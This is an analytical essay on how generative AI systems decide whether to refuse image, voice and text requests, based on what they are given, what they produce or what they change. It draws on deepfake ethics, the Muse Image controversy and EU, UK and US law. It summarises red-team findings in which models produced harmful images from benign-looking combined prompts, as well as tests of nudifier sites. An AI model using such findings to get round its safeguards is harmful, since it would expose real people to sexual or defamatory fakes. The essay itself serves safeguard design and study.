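# Should an AI system refuse because of what it is given or because of what it produces?

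## The two criteria and where a system applies them

Generative AI systems can edit a photograph, copy a voice from a recording, or write in the style of a particular person. The companies that run these systems limit such uses, and every limit needs a criterion, a fact about the request that makes the system refuse. That criterion could be the input, meaning the photo, recording or writings the user supplies, or the output, meaning what the finished picture, audio or text depicts. The difference matters more now that ordinary chatbots accept pictures as well as produce them. When OpenAI (2025) built image generation into ChatGPT, it listed transforming uploaded images among the new capabilities that brought new risks.

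Suppose a user uploads a photo of a colleague at an office party, fully dressed and smiling, and makes three requests: brighten the picture, show the colleague as a defendant in court, and show the colleague in underwear. Brightening is a routine edit that phones make automatically. The courtroom and underwear pictures could get the colleague fired, or at least cause considerable distress.

An *input rule* makes the system refuse because of what the user gives it. Under the rule "do not edit photos of real people," for example, the system refuses all three requests because they use the same photo. It won't even brighten it.

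An *output rule* makes the system refuse because of what the result depicts or says, regardless of the input. For example, a rule against producing sexual or violent images would allow the brightened picture and the courtroom picture, since a clothed person standing in a dock is neither sexual nor violent. It would block the underwear picture only if underwear counts as sexual, and then it would also stop a clothing shop from getting a catalogue picture of an invented model in underwear. A broader output rule against false depictions of real people would cover the courtroom picture, but nobody can tell from the finished picture alone whether the person exists or whether the trial took place.

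Under a *change rule*, the system compares the result with the input and refuses because of what it added or altered. For example, the rule "Do not undress a person or add signs of a crime" allows the brightening, since the colleague looks the same afterwards. It forbids the courtroom picture, which adds an accusation, and the underwear picture, which removes clothes.

If *x* is the material supplied and *y* is the result, an input rule depends only on *x*, an output rule only on *y*, and a change rule on both. An input rule therefore treats two requests that start from the same photo alike, and an output rule treats a picture of the colleague the same as an identical picture of someone who does not exist. A change rule can distinguish the cases in each pair, but it needs both the original photo and the result, so the system must generate or predict the result before applying the rule.

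A typed instruction is part of what the system receives, but a system that refuses "put her in underwear" is predicting the output. It is applying an output rule or a change rule before it generates anything. So the choice of criterion is separate from the choice of when to check it.

### Harmful material and other people's material

"Input rule" covers two different ideas. One is that the material is harmful in itself, like a photo of a beating. The other concerns whose data it is. The colleague's party photo is harmless, and the objection is that the colleague never agreed to let anyone edit it.

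In *Text-Aware, Vision-Blind*, Yang, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested how image-editing systems treat harmful material. They paired each of 660 images, half of them unsafe, across 11 risk categories such as violence and hate, with the same nine instructions. Some instructions were neutral ("adjust the brightness"), some asked the system to blur or tone down sensitive content, and some asked it to make harmful content more prominent. Google's and OpenAI's systems, both now older models, blocked only 24.2% and 22.4% of the neutral edits on unsafe images. They blocked 87.1% and 81.6% of the edits with a harmful aim, and these rates differed by less than half a percentage point between safe and unsafe images. Both systems therefore based their refusals mostly on the output the user wanted.

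Yang and colleagues score refusing to brighten a violent photo as better than complying, but they call the point debatable. The harm already exists and the edit may add none, though a sharper copy of a hateful or sexual image may spread further. A clearer drawback of a strict input rule is that it also blocks edits that would make an image safer. Both systems refused about a fifth of the requests to blur or soften an unsafe picture, and those refusals don't seem to protect anyone.

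Rules about *whose data* a system is given look different. *Editing on the Generative Manifold* (2026), a paper on image-editing methods, recommends requiring explicit consent for identity-preserving portrait edits of identifiable people. OpenAI's *Sora 2* system card describes a broader rule for the first release of the company's video generator, which restricted uploads of images featuring a photorealistic person. Later, according to OpenAI's *Creating with Sora safely*, users could upload such photos after attesting that the people in them had consented, and the resulting videos faced stricter limits than other videos of real people. This later policy combines the two criteria, since the input no longer determines on its own whether the system refuses, but it does determine how strict the limits on the output are.

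Any rule of this sort depends on whether the person in a photo is real and whether they agreed, but a photo does not show either fact. *Operationalizing NCII and CSAM Law in the Age of AI* (2026) lists detecting a real, identifiable person in an image as an open problem. (NCII is non-consensual intimate imagery, meaning sexual or nude images of a recognisable person made or shared without that person's agreement; CSAM is child sexual abuse material.) *@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit* (2026) examined 1,526 conversations in which people asked Grok, the chatbot on the social network X, for intimate images. In 1,469 of them, users referred to the person shown as someone other than themselves, but the researchers could not establish consent in any case.

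An input check meant to protect real people can also block a picture that shows no real person. In a post on Google's developer forum, *Veo 3.1 image-to-video blocks wholesome commercial storyboard*, a user reported that Google's video generator rejected a picture another Google model had generated, of a grandfather and grandson on a forest path. One forum post is weak evidence, and Google may want to be strict about every image of a child, including generated ones.

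### Where the criteria disagree

The table shows each combination of answers to the two questions. It is based on the assumptions that the input rule forbids using any real person's photo, recording or writings, and that the output rule's checker detects any harmful result it is given.

| | Harmless output | Harmful output |
|---|---|---|
| **Real person's data supplied** | *Input rule refuses, output rule allows.* Image: brighten a colleague's photo. Voice: remove the hiss from a recording of a late grandfather. Text: draft a thank-you note in a manager's style from her old emails, at her request. | *Both refuse.* Image: put the colleague in underwear. Voice: clone a daughter's voice to beg her parents for money. Text: use a colleague's emails to forge a confession of theft. |
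| **No real person's data supplied** | *Both allow.* Image: draw an avatar of an invented person. Voice: have a stock synthetic voice read a recipe. Text: write a letter from a character in a novel. | *Input rule allows, output rule refuses.* Image: show a politician taking a bribe, from the name alone. Voice: have a stock voice pose as a bank and ask for a PIN. Text: invent a racist statement for a named politician. |

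The two rules lead to different decisions when someone supplies a real person's data for a harmless purpose, and when someone makes harmful content without supplying any such data. In the first case, the input rule is too strict because it blocks ordinary requests. A *consent check*, meaning any step meant to establish that the person whose data is used has agreed, can let some of these requests through. It can allow the thank-you note if the manager agrees, but it can't help with the request involving the late grandfather because he can't give consent.

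In the harmful case the input rule is too lax, and a consent check doesn't help because nobody uploaded anything that could trigger it. A model that learned a politician's face in training can depict the politician from the name alone. A company that starts from consent therefore usually ends up with an output rule as well. OpenAI's *Launching Sora responsibly* describes controls that let people decide who may use their recorded face and voice, along with measures that block depictions of public figures who have not opted in. A change rule adds nothing in these cases, because with no input to compare, everything in the result counts as added and the rule becomes an output rule.

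The argument depends heavily on its assumption about the checker, though. The courtroom picture belongs in the harmful column only because it shows a real colleague at a trial that never happened. A checker that looks for sex and violence will classify it as harmless, along with the brightened photo.

### Where a refusal can happen

A rule starts as a written policy in which staff set out what the system should refuse, and every later step is an attempt to carry out that policy. *Thoughts on setting policy for new AI capabilities*, by a member of OpenAI's staff, describes a move away from blanket refusals in sensitive areas and towards preventing real-world harm. That approach counts against broad input rules, since a ban on all photos of real people, for example, is a blanket refusal.

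The model itself can also refuse, because developers train it to decline certain requests and answer with an explanation instead of the content. In *UniSAFE*, Lee, Cho and colleagues (2026) distinguish this model-level refusal from a system-level one, where a separate filter blocks the request and the user gets an error message or nothing. They tested GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5, which newer models have since replaced. Every refusal on tasks with image output was system-level, while most of GPT-5's refusals on tasks with text output came from the model itself. Designers may therefore have to rely on filters to stop fake photos, though training the model may help more with forged letters.

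An *input classifier* is a model that examines the request and the uploaded material before anything is generated. It is the natural place to apply an input rule, and it avoids generating pictures that nobody will see. It can also attempt an output rule by predicting the result, but prediction is difficult when each piece looks harmless. Lee and colleagues wrote 6,802 test cases in which the parts seem safe and only the combination is harmful. Adding pictures to the request made harmful output more common in some cases but not all. GPT-5 produced harmful images in 26.4% of the cases that used text alone, 29.0% of those that edited a picture, and 34.8% of those that merged several pictures. For Gemini 2.5, the rates were 44.0%, 51.6%, and 43.5%.

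An *output classifier* examines the finished result before the user sees it, so it doesn't need to predict anything. *Towards Policy-Adaptive Image Guardrail* (2026) illustrates how an output rule affects users. The researchers had planned to edit harmful images into safe ones and safe images into harmful ones, but Google's Nano Banana editor would not produce explicit harmful content, so they only edited harmful images into safe ones.

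An output classifier can't compare the result with the original picture if it receives only the result. *VisualErase* (2026) reports a case where that may have mattered. The researchers sent a commercial image service a photo of Taylor Swift with an instruction to make her unrecognisable, for privacy, and the service rejected the request at the output stage. If the edit followed the instruction, a change rule would have given no reason to refuse, because the system had removed a likeness (the features by which people can recognise someone) and added no harm.

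To apply a change rule, a designer needs a *joint check*, a classifier that judges the request, the uploaded material and, where available, the result together. Large products combine several checks. For example, OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* describes checks on the request, on the uploaded picture, on the two together, and on the result.

Finally, the company can act against the account. OpenAI's *Strengthening the fight against online child sexual abuse* announced interventions that interrupt harmful behaviour. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Releases Free CSAM Detection Tool and ChatGPT Warnings* (2026), ChatGPT now responds to attempts to find abusive material by showing a warning, removing the conversation and imposing a 24-hour pause. Repeated violations can lead to longer restrictions, account closure or a report to the authorities. Such action comes too late to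 stop the first image, but it can draw on a pattern that no single request reveals, such as a user uploading photos of twenty different classmates in one evening.

### Counting the mistakes

Each of these checks misses some violating cases and blocks some acceptable ones. *Recall* is the share of violating cases that a check catches, and the *false-positive rate* is the share of acceptable cases that it blocks.

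Suppose a service receives 1,000 requests to edit photos of colleagues. Fifty would humiliate the person shown and 950 are harmless. A joint check blocks 45 of the 50 and 19 of the 950, so its recall is 45/50, or 90%, and its false-positive rate is 19/950, or 2%. Whether those rates are good enough depends on how common abuse is. If only five of the 1,000 requests were humiliating, the same check would block four or five of them and about 20 harmless ones, so most of its refusals would be mistakes. Volume also matters. OpenAI's *Introducing Images 2.6* (2026) reports that the company produces 4 billion images a week, and a 2% false-positive rate on 4 billion acceptable images would mean 80 million wrongful blocks.

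Companies use more than one stage because one check can catch violations that another misses. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (2026) reports a test in which the company wrote prompts designed to break its policy, and an automated grader judged 685 of the resulting images to be violations. The check on prompts caught 529 of them (77.2%) and the check on images caught 598 (87.3%). Together they caught 658 (96.1%), because the prompt check caught 60 that the image check missed.

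*Over-refusal* means refusing requests that the policy was not meant to forbid. It differs from a classifier's false positives because it can happen even when the classifier makes no errors. If the rule for the 1,000 requests described earlier is "do not edit photos of real people," a perfect classifier blocks all 1,000, and every block is correct under the wording of the rule. But if the policy was meant to prevent humiliation, the service has caught all 50 bad requests and over-refused the other 950. Lowering that number requires changing the rule, because the classifier already applies it perfectly.

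Even when the policy targets the output, checking early tends to reject more harmless requests. In the tests in *SafeEditor* (2025), which concern images made from text alone, a filter on the prompt wrongly rejected between 17% and 29% of harmless cases, while a filter on the finished image rejected between 10% and 17%. This compares one particular filter with another, so it is weak support for a general rule, but one would expect a prompt filter to make more errors because it has to predict the image instead of examining it.

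The choice of test pictures can shift such figures just as much. Based on the allow rates Yang and colleagues report, Google's system blocked about 11% of harmless edits to safe pictures with themes close to forbidden ones, and OpenAI's blocked about 7%. On 200 everyday photos, the rates were 3.6% and 0.7%.

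## Deciding which harm the rule should prevent

A ban on editing photos of real people goes too far if its purpose is only to prevent humiliation, but its refusals may be correct if the purpose is to stop anyone from using a person's photo without that person's permission. So a designer has to decide which harm to prevent before deciding whether the system should refuse based on its input or its output.

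Five harms recur in arguments about synthetic media: using someone's data without their consent, degrading them sexually, deceiving other people, damaging a reputation, and causing harm that needs no real victim, as with a fake photo of an explosion. One picture can involve several of these. A fake nude of a colleague that circulates at work probably involves the first four. Cases that involve only one harm are more useful because they show which rule that harm supports.

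### The Muse Image case

Muse Image, an image generator that Meta released inside its Meta AI chatbot on 7 July 2026, provides a fairly clear example of the first harm. One feature let users tag an Instagram account and "bring specific Instagram profiles right into your images," in Meta's words (quoted in Tubefilter, 2026). According to Axios' *Meta's new AI image maker draws fire over consent*, users could tag any adult's public account. Meta included these accounts by default, so people who objected had to opt out, and it did not notify people when someone made a picture of them.

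The objections came quickly. On 8 July the talent agency CAA called on Meta to protect people by default and let them opt in (TheWrap, *CAA Calls on Meta to Tighten Muse AI Likeness Protections*). A day later the American actors' union SAG-AFTRA urged its members and all other Instagram users to opt out. The union rejected anything other than "a clear and conspicuous opt-in" (Bueno Rebolledo and Dey, *Meta scraps AI image feature days after launch following privacy backlash*). The advocacy group Public Citizen complained that people's faces had become "raw material for someone else's AI experiment." In Australia, the member of parliament Allegra Spender also objected to including people automatically (AdNews, *Meta muzzles Muse*, 2026).

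Meta answered that its tool had protections against violent, sexual or defamatory images of real people. That is an output rule, and it doesn't answer the objection. Even if the protections worked perfectly, a stranger could use the feature to put someone's face on a birthday card. The card would be harmless and pass every check, but the person on it would never have agreed. CAA demanded "clear, documented consent" for any use of a person's likeness.

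Meta removed the feature on 10 July, three days after launch. In an update to its launch post, *Introducing Muse Image* (2026), the company said it had intended to give people control over whether others could reference their public content, and that the feature had "missed the mark."

The critics also worried about harmful pictures. SAG-AFTRA mentioned the "obvious dangers and harms" of such use, and *Meta's Muse image rollout shows why transparency matters in AI* (2026), by the law firm CMS, lists impersonation and scams among the concerns. A stricter output rule might have reduced those risks. But the remedy the union asked for was consent, as it had been after OpenAI released Sora 2. The union's leaders wrote then, in a memo quoted by TheWrap, "Opt-out isn't consent." CAA and SAG-AFTRA represent people who earn money from their faces, so their anger is weak evidence about what an ordinary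 Instagram user minds.

CMS describes the concern as the use of public posts to train the generator, while Meta described users referencing an account when they made a picture. The difference matters because an input rule can refuse a reference photo when a request arrives, but it can't remove what a model has already learned from a photo in training. Opting out had a similar limit, since CMS reports that people did not know whether Meta would keep or delete pictures that users had already made of them.

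Removing the feature also left most of the underlying ability in place. According to Meta's *Introducing Muse Image and Muse Video* (2026), the model can combine many reference pictures, including pictures of people. A user who has a colleague's photo can still supply it, though Meta no longer fetches it from Instagram. If the wrong was using a face without consent, it seems strange that who supplies the photo should matter much.

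### Public photos and the setting they came from

One theory of privacy can explain why it might matter. Nissenbaum (2004), in *Privacy as Contextual Integrity*, argues that people should gather and pass on information only in ways that fit the setting it belongs to. Nissenbaum (2019), in *Contextual Integrity Up and Down the Data Food Chain*, describes each flow of information by five features: the person it is about, the sender, the recipient, the type of information, and the *transmission principle*, the condition under which the information passes. Examples of such conditions include consent, confidentiality and a legal requirement.

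A change in any of the five can violate privacy, even if the information was already public. Nissenbaum's example is a video camera in a public place. People can't see who is watching them through the camera, as they could if a passer-by were watching. That difference matters even though, as the camera's defenders point out, any passer-by could see the same people.

The same comparison applies to Muse Image. The photo and the person in it stayed the same. Before the launch, Instagram showed the photo to people who looked at the account. Afterwards, Meta also passed it to an image generator whenever a stranger asked. This changed both the recipient and the condition under which the photo was shared, since people had posted their photos for others to look at. So the accounts being public doesn't settle whether the new use was acceptable. A company that fetches photos itself is also doing something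 different from one that accepts a photo its user already has.

The theory has a gap for editing, though. Suppose the colleague from the office party sends the photo to a friend, who could either look at it or turn it into an underwear picture. The sender, recipient, subject and type of information are the same in both cases, and only the friend's use of the photo differs. Nissenbaum writes that she is increasingly persuaded that the theory may need a sixth feature for *use*. For image editing it pretty clearly does. But once use counts, the theory no longer supports a pure input rule, because the use of a photo in an editor is the picture the user wants to make.

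Nissenbaum also denies that consent alone decides whether sharing information is acceptable. A new flow of information that breaks an established norm can still be justified, depending on the interests of the people it affects, wider ethical and political values, and the purposes of the setting. In healthcare, for example, she thinks that stopping the spread of disease may justify sharing patients' information against their wishes. A designer who accepts this view would want a rule that treats a photo from a private chat differently from a press photo, and would then need a way to tell which one the user has uploaded.

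### Pictures that nobody else will see

The philosopher Carl Öhman invented a case that removes almost every ordinary harm. A woman posts pictures of herself online, and a man uses them to make a pornographic *deepfake*, a realistic synthetic image or recording of a real person. The technology makes it impossible for her to find out or for him to show it to anyone. Öhman believes most people would still think the man is doing something wrong. But most people don't condemn private sexual fantasies, and it is hard to say how the hidden deepfake is different. Öhman calls this the "pervert's dilemma."

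Öhman's solution is to look at the whole practice instead of the single case. Pornographic deepfakes mostly depict women, for a mostly male audience, and he argues that the practice helps reduce women to sexual objects even if one hidden video changes nothing for the woman in it. Kirkpatrick (2026), in *Deepfakes at Face Value*, replies that such a video would also wrong a rich, powerful man. He argues that gender oppression may explain why the practice is so serious but can't be the only thing wrong with the single case.

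This is a good reply if the question is what one man did wrong. Öhman's perspective seems more natural for a company, because its rule applies to everyone who makes the same kind of request. His argument also favours an output rule, since the practice he objects to is defined by the content it produces. It would be just as bad if the system knew the women's faces from training and nobody uploaded a photo.

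Kirkpatrick's own explanation gives some support to a rule based on the input. He argues that people have an interest in deciding who may use their face and voice to generate new performances, and that ignoring this interest wrongs them even if no harm follows. He compares this to forging a cheque. Suppose Alice owes Bob £50 and intends to pay, but Bob steals her chequebook and forges a cheque to himself for exactly £50. Bob has received the right amount, but he has still wronged Alice, because it was up to her to authorise the payment.

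Kirkpatrick then applies this to a pornographic actor. A deepfaker films a body double re-enacting one of the actor's real scenes, frame by frame, and puts the actor's face on the double. The fake looks the same as the film the actor agreed to release. An output rule has to treat the two videos alike, but Kirkpatrick thinks the fake wrongs the actor and the original doesn't. If he is right, at least one wrong can't be detected from the output alone, and this is probably the best philosophical case for asking where the material came from.

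Kirkpatrick accepts some uses of a person's picture without their consent, such as showing a stranger's photo to a hairdresser, painting a celebrity from a photo, or drawing a crude cartoon of a politician. In these cases, he argues, a human uses their own skill to interpret the person, whereas a deepfake system processes the person's face as raw material for a new performance. On that view, brightening the colleague's photo presumably wrongs nobody, because the result doesn't show the colleague doing anything new. So even this argument supports something closer to a change rule with a consent check, not the rule "do not edit photos of real people." The check would require the person's agreement when the system would make them appear to do something they never did.

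However, the distinction between interpreting and processing is hard to maintain. If a user asks an AI system for the same crude cartoon of the politician, the user contributes one sentence and the system processes the face. Kirkpatrick's view seems to require the politician's permission, which would be terrible for satire. It also seems to allow a talented painter to produce a photorealistic nude of a neighbour, though knowing that it was painted by hand probably would not reassure the neighbour.

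Story and Jenkins, two other philosophers whom Kirkpatrick quotes, object to spreading false depictions of someone because it tampers with that person's social identity. But they find it "not obvious" that a man who keeps his deepfake pornography to himself does anything inherently wrong. Kirkpatrick admits that the two sides may have reached a stalemate of intuitions.

Neither he nor Öhman offers survey figures for what "most people" think. Le and Döring (2026), in *Perspectives on Non-consensual Deepfake Pornography*, analysed Reddit discussions started by perpetrators, victims and bystanders. Some users replied with support and moral reflection, while others played down the harm or showed fascination with the technology. This suggests that not everyone condemns these deepfakes. But Reddit users choose which threads to answer, so a designer can't use their replies to estimate what share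 of the public objects to making such images and what share objects only to sharing them.

A designer can often avoid deciding whether the harm lies in making an image or in sharing it. An image generator can refuse to make a picture, but it can't control the file once the user has downloaded it, so no real product can offer Öhman's guarantees that the picture will stay private. Even a company that objects only to sharing therefore has a good reason to refuse to make a sexual deepfake. It has a much weaker reason to refuse the birthday card, because sharing the card would do little harm.

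### How the picture portrays someone

de Ruiter (2021), in *The Distinct Wrong of Deepfakes*, takes a position between these views. She thinks deepfakes are suspect but not wrong in themselves, and she judges each one by whether the person would object to the portrayal, whether it deceives viewers, and what its maker intended. The first factor matters most to her. She defends a right to *digital self-representation*: others may not manipulate realistic digital versions of a person's face or voice to show that person in ways they would object to.

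De Ruiter takes part of her argument from Kant, who held that nobody should treat other people merely as means. But many acts ignore what someone wants, so this principle alone doesn't explain why a fake video feels so personal. She therefore adds an idea from the philosopher Maurice Merleau-Ponty, that people *are* their bodies and don't merely have them. Others recognise a person by face and voice, so a fake of either interferes with who that person is to other people. She cites a woman named Kate, who found herself in a deepfake sex video and described desperately wanting to say, "That's not me!"

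Unlike CAA, de Ruiter doesn't always require explicit consent. A deepfake can be acceptable if the person depicted would probably not disapprove. The system can't find out whether that person objects, but designers can use the type of output as a workable default, since almost everyone would object to a fake nude and almost nobody would object to better lighting.

The default fails for people whose objections are unusual or depend on their own lives. A woman who always wears a headscarf in public may be horrified by a picture of herself without one. A nudity classifier would not flag the picture, and an output rule could block it only by banning pictures of women's hair. A change rule could catch it because the scarf is in the input and missing from the output.

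Consent can also be insufficient. De Ruiter imagines an extremist politician whose campaign orders a fake recording of him insulting a minority, to raise ethnic tensions and win votes. He agrees to it, and a clear label tells listeners that it is fake. A consent check would allow the recording, but the politician has no authority to waive the minority's complaint. To refuse this request, the system needs an output rule about what the recording says.

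Even if the main problem with deepfakes is that they portray people against their will, a rule can treat sexual ones more strictly because their victims report shock and violation. A designer can give those reactions extra weight without believing that there is anything wrong with sex work. *OnlyFans and Deep Fake Porn* (Räsänen, 2026) argues that people who accept online sex work can't consistently judge pornographic deepfakes to be worse than other deepfakes. This doesn't seem right, since someone who accepts boxing can still think that an unwanted punch is worse than an unwanted handshake.

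### Deception and reputation

Deception wrongs the people who see the picture, so the agreement of the person in it is irrelevant. De Ruiter notes that a deepfake deceives only if somebody believes it, so a clear warning can often prevent the deception without a refusal. Meta's Muse Image puts an invisible watermark in its pictures so that people can check whether Meta's AI made them. This may help viewers who check, but it does nothing for the person on the birthday card. Kirkpatrick likewise argues that admitting to a forgery doesn't make it permissible.

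An output classifier is poorly suited to detecting deception, because the false claim is often not in the image itself. De Ruiter repeats a report that people relabelled a video of a person burning to death and uploaded it again in several countries, where it incited violence. The deception needed only a false caption, not AI. Similarly, a generated picture of a flooded city could be a still from a disaster film or a fake news photo, and the pixels may be identical.

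A change rule, which compares the result with the input, helps with some of these cases. De Ruiter describes a prediction that software will be able to adjust the faces of people listening to a political candidate so that the crowd looks bored or seems to leer. The original footage and footage of a bored crowd are both acceptable on their own. The deception lies entirely in the change from one to the other, so only a change rule addresses it.

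The picture of the colleague in court damages the colleague's reputation by showing a trial that never happened. But if a journalist sharpens a real photo of a minister taking a bribe, the minister's reputation deservedly suffers too. A rule against all reputational damage would protect the guilty along with the innocent. Under a change rule, the system could sharpen the photo but refuse to add a bribe, although the rule wouldn't help it detect whether the original photo was fake.

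Preventing reputational damage is also too narrow a purpose for a rule on sexual deepfakes. De Ruiter points out that such a video would wrong the person in it even if nobody else ever saw it.

### Harm without a real victim

Some objectionable pictures show nobody in particular. *Deepfakes, Deep Harms* (2022) discusses pornography that combines parts of different women into one character, who cannot consent. The women are real, but a system that looks for a recognisable person may find nobody whose consent it could check.

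Sexual images of invented children are the clearest case for an output rule. There may be no photo to trace and no real person whose consent is missing, and a child's consent could never make such an image acceptable anyway. The usual argument for refusing is that these images normalise abuse or encourage people to abuse real children. This claim about viewers' behaviour could turn out to be weaker than its supporters think, but a company doesn't need certainty to refuse. Refusing deprives legitimate users of almost nothing, and an exception for invented children would require the system to establish that a realistic child in a picture does not exist.

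A fabricated news event is a harder case. If someone posts a realistic generated photo of an explosion at a railway station as breaking news, and nobody in it is recognisable, an input rule has nothing to examine. The photo harms everyone who panics and, more slowly, everyone who relies on recordings to learn what happened. Kirkpatrick summarises the philosopher Regina Rini's argument that recordings act as a backstop for testimony because they correct false accounts and discourage lying. As fakes become common, liars also find it easier to dismiss genuine recordings, which de Ruiter discusses as the "liar's dividend."

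Yet refusing every picture of an explosion would be absurd, because film-makers, game designers and novelists' publishers often want them. The drawback of a broad output rule is therefore much greater here than for sexual images of children, even though neither kind of picture has a real person in it. A narrower rule could refuse pictures that imitate a news broadcast or name a real place and date, and label the rest. It would not stop a user from adding a false caption afterwards.

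## Wording the rule in law and in usage policies

Even after a designer has decided which harm to prevent, small differences in a rule's wording change which pictures it covers. Lawmakers have done a lot of work on such wording for sexual deepfakes since 2025, so their texts are a good source. Four requests help to compare these texts. In each, the user wants a realistic picture, and no real person has agreed to it.

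- **Beach photo:** brighten a photo of a friend in swimwear.
- **Undressing:** turn a clothed photo of a real adult into a nude.
- **Invented nude:** generate a nude adult who does not exist.
- **Lookalike:** generate a nude of an invented adult whose face happens to resemble a real woman the user has never seen.

### The EU ban

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) added a ban on sexual deepfake systems to Article 5 of the AI Act, which lists forbidden practices. The ban has applied since 2 December 2026. The European Commission's original proposal did not include it, according to *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026) by the law firm Cuatrecasas. National governments and the European Parliament each added a version to their negotiating positions in March 2026.

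The ban covers selling, supplying or using certain AI systems. Its main phrases look at different things:

| Words in the regulation | What they look at | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| "generates or manipulates" | What the tool does | Covers pictures made from text as well as edited photos |
| "realistic images, videos, audio or similar material" | Output | Leaves out cartoons |
| "an identifiable natural person's intimate parts" | Output, and whether the person exists | Leaves out invented people |
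| "explicit consent for that generation or manipulation" | Consent | Requires agreement to this particular picture |
| "does not increase the exposure of any depicted intimate parts" | Change | Allows edits that reveal nothing more |
| "intended purpose" and "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" | The tool's purpose and design | Decides which companies are responsible |

The result is mostly an output rule with an exception for consent. The person shown must consent, and having once posed for a nude photo does not count as consent to a new one.

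The regulation's recitals are introductory notes that guide how courts read the articles. Recital 12 lists the intimate parts as the genitals, pubic area, anus, exposed buttocks, and exposed female breasts, nipples or areolae. A picture of the colleague from the office party in ordinary underwear therefore falls outside the ban. Under the recital, "realistic" describes the person and not the scene, so a lifelike nude of a politician riding a dragon would count. The fake body doesn't have to look like the politician's real one, as long as the politician is identifiable.

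Paragraph 1b is a change rule in law. Under it, an edit is not "manipulation" if it neither exposes more of any intimate parts shown nor alters the nature of any sexual activity shown. Recital 12 gives three examples: changing the background, adding a text heading, and enhancing contrast or brightness. A system may therefore brighten the beach photo even if the friend is topless, though an output classifier that looks for nudity would flag the result. The rule probably doesn't allow brightening a very dark photo if that reveals a body nobody could see before.

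A change rule like this compares the output with the input, however bad the input is. If someone has already made a fake nude of a colleague with another tool, brightening the image exposes nothing more, so paragraph 1b seems to allow the edit. A company could avoid this by refusing to edit any nude photo, but it would then also refuse a photographer retouching pictures of a consenting model.

The wording also creates a problem with face swaps. Suppose a user supplies a real pornographic picture and asks the system to replace the actor's face with a colleague's. The body is as exposed as before and the sexual act is the same, but the colleague, who wasn't in the original picture, now appears naked. A court would probably treat this as generating a new image of the colleague, because any other reading would defeat the purpose of the ban. But a classifier that only compared the amount of bare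 skin before and after would find no difference. A designer who copies paragraph 1b should therefore check, for each person shown, whether the result exposes them more than the input did.

### Which systems the EU ban covers

A company breaks the ban if it supplies a system whose intended purpose is to make the forbidden material. It also breaks the ban if it supplies a system without "reasonable and adequate" safeguards and the material is a foreseeable result that users can reproduce without significant technical modification. Köver (2026) points out in *Wie die EU sexualisierte Deepfakes eindämmen will* that the ban therefore covers general image generators and chatbots as well as "nudifiers", tools made specifically to undress people in photos. Someone who removes the safeguards from an openly released model becomes responsible for the modified system.

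The law lets companies choose where to put the check. Recital 12 lists data cleaning, refusal training, checks on prompts, output controls and content filters among the possible measures. Under the recital, measures are adequate if they match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent the material or sufficiently reduce its likelihood. So a company can use an input classifier to enforce a rule that is mainly about outputs, as long as the classifier meets that standard. The company must also correct misuse that it observes or that others report, so a safeguard that was adequate at launch may not stay adequate.

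Under Recital 12, companies whose systems are intended to make nudes of real people should reliably collect and demonstrate the depicted person's consent. Most nudifier sites seem to rely on a checkbox that the user ticks, which hardly meets that standard. In *The EU's ban on AI nudifiers starts today*, Mantzarlis (2026) reports a test of ten such sites with a photorealistic AI-generated picture, used to avoid submitting a real person's photo without consent. None rejected the picture because of its content, and six showed a nude result for free.

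This result doesn't prove that the sites broke the EU's rule, because the woman in the picture is not an identifiable natural person. A site that could perfectly distinguish real faces from invented ones would be free to undress her. These sites probably can't, but a test with an invented face can't show whether they can. Mantzarlis suggests letting regulators see everything about how the sites process uploads, or creating a legal safe harbour for tests with real photos that people donate.

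The ban on *using* a system is narrower than the ban on supplying one. It applies to a "deployer" who uses the system for the purpose of making the forbidden material. The definition quoted in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Prohibited AI Practices* excludes anyone using AI in "a personal non-professional activity", so a man at home who uses AI to make a nude image from a colleague's photo doesn't break this law, though he may break others. A portrait studio that retouches passport photos with a poorly protected tool doesn't break it either, because its purpose is lawful.

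Fines can reach €35 million or, for a company, 7% of its worldwide annual turnover, according to the European Commission's *EU ban on AI 'nudification' apps starts to apply*. The Commission is taking comments on draft guidelines until 8 January 2027, so the official reading of some phrases may still change.

### The UK offences

Section 138 of the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, in force since February 2026, made it a crime in England and Wales to intentionally create a "purported intimate image" of another adult without that person's consent. The image has to look like a photo or film of the person in an intimate state. Asking for such an image is a separate offence, even if nobody makes the image. Neither offence requires anyone to share the image, so the law covers the secret deepfake in Öhman's dilemma.

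This is again an output rule combined with consent, but both parts differ from the EU's. An "intimate state" includes having breasts, buttocks or genitals covered only by underwear, so the picture of the colleague in underwear, which the EU ban does not cover, can be a crime in England. Swimwear is harder to classify, since a bikini covers about as much as underwear. A person who reasonably believes that the person shown has consented does not commit the English offence, but the EU text has no such exception.

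The UK has a separate rule for tools. Section 99 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026*, in force since 29 June 2026, makes it an offence to make, adapt, supply or offer to supply a thing "for use as a generator of purported intimate images." A "thing" can be a program, electronic information or a service. A tool is covered if "a reasonable person (having regard to all the circumstances)" would consider that it was for that use, so a company can't avoid liability by calling its nudifier a fashion app. The maximum sentence is three years in prison.

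Consent appears only in a defence, which requires the accused to prove that they took "all reasonable steps" to prevent people from using the tool to make such images without the depicted person's consent. Putting this burden on the tool's maker seems right, since the maker is the one who knows which checks exist. Designers should therefore probably keep records of the steps they considered and why they rejected any of them. The maker of a general photo editor is in a better position than the maker of a nudifier, because a reasonable person would not normally say that the editor is supplied for making fake nudes. But "all the circumstances" could include advertisements or a well-known pattern of abuse.

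The words "supplies or offers to supply" might also cover people who only direct users to a tool. For *Targeted and Ignored*, Shultz, Heumann and colleagues (2026) searched 200 websites for all 720 members of the European Parliament and found 22 of them on "gateway" pages, which link to AI generation tools beside a named politician's biography or portrait. Such a link arguably offers the tool, but the EU's language about placing a system on the market fits it less well. Shultz and colleagues recommend that the EU rules cover gateway sites too.

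The rules on child sexual abuse material do not depend on consent. The EU regulation bans systems that generate or manipulate such material, with an exception for conduct that national law permits, such as police work and legitimate safety testing. Section 72 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* covers making, adapting, possessing, supplying or offering a tool made for creating such images, with a maximum sentence of five years. The offence on adult images does not cover possession. Section 72 was not yet in force in the version of the Act published in August 2026.

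### The US definitions

The TAKE IT DOWN Act, which became US federal law in May 2025, regulates the publication of intimate pictures, not their creation. It defines a "digital forgery" as an intimate picture of an identifiable person that was made with AI or other technical means, including by altering a real picture. The picture counts only if a reasonable person, viewing it as a whole, would find it "indistinguishable from an authentic visual depiction of the individual."

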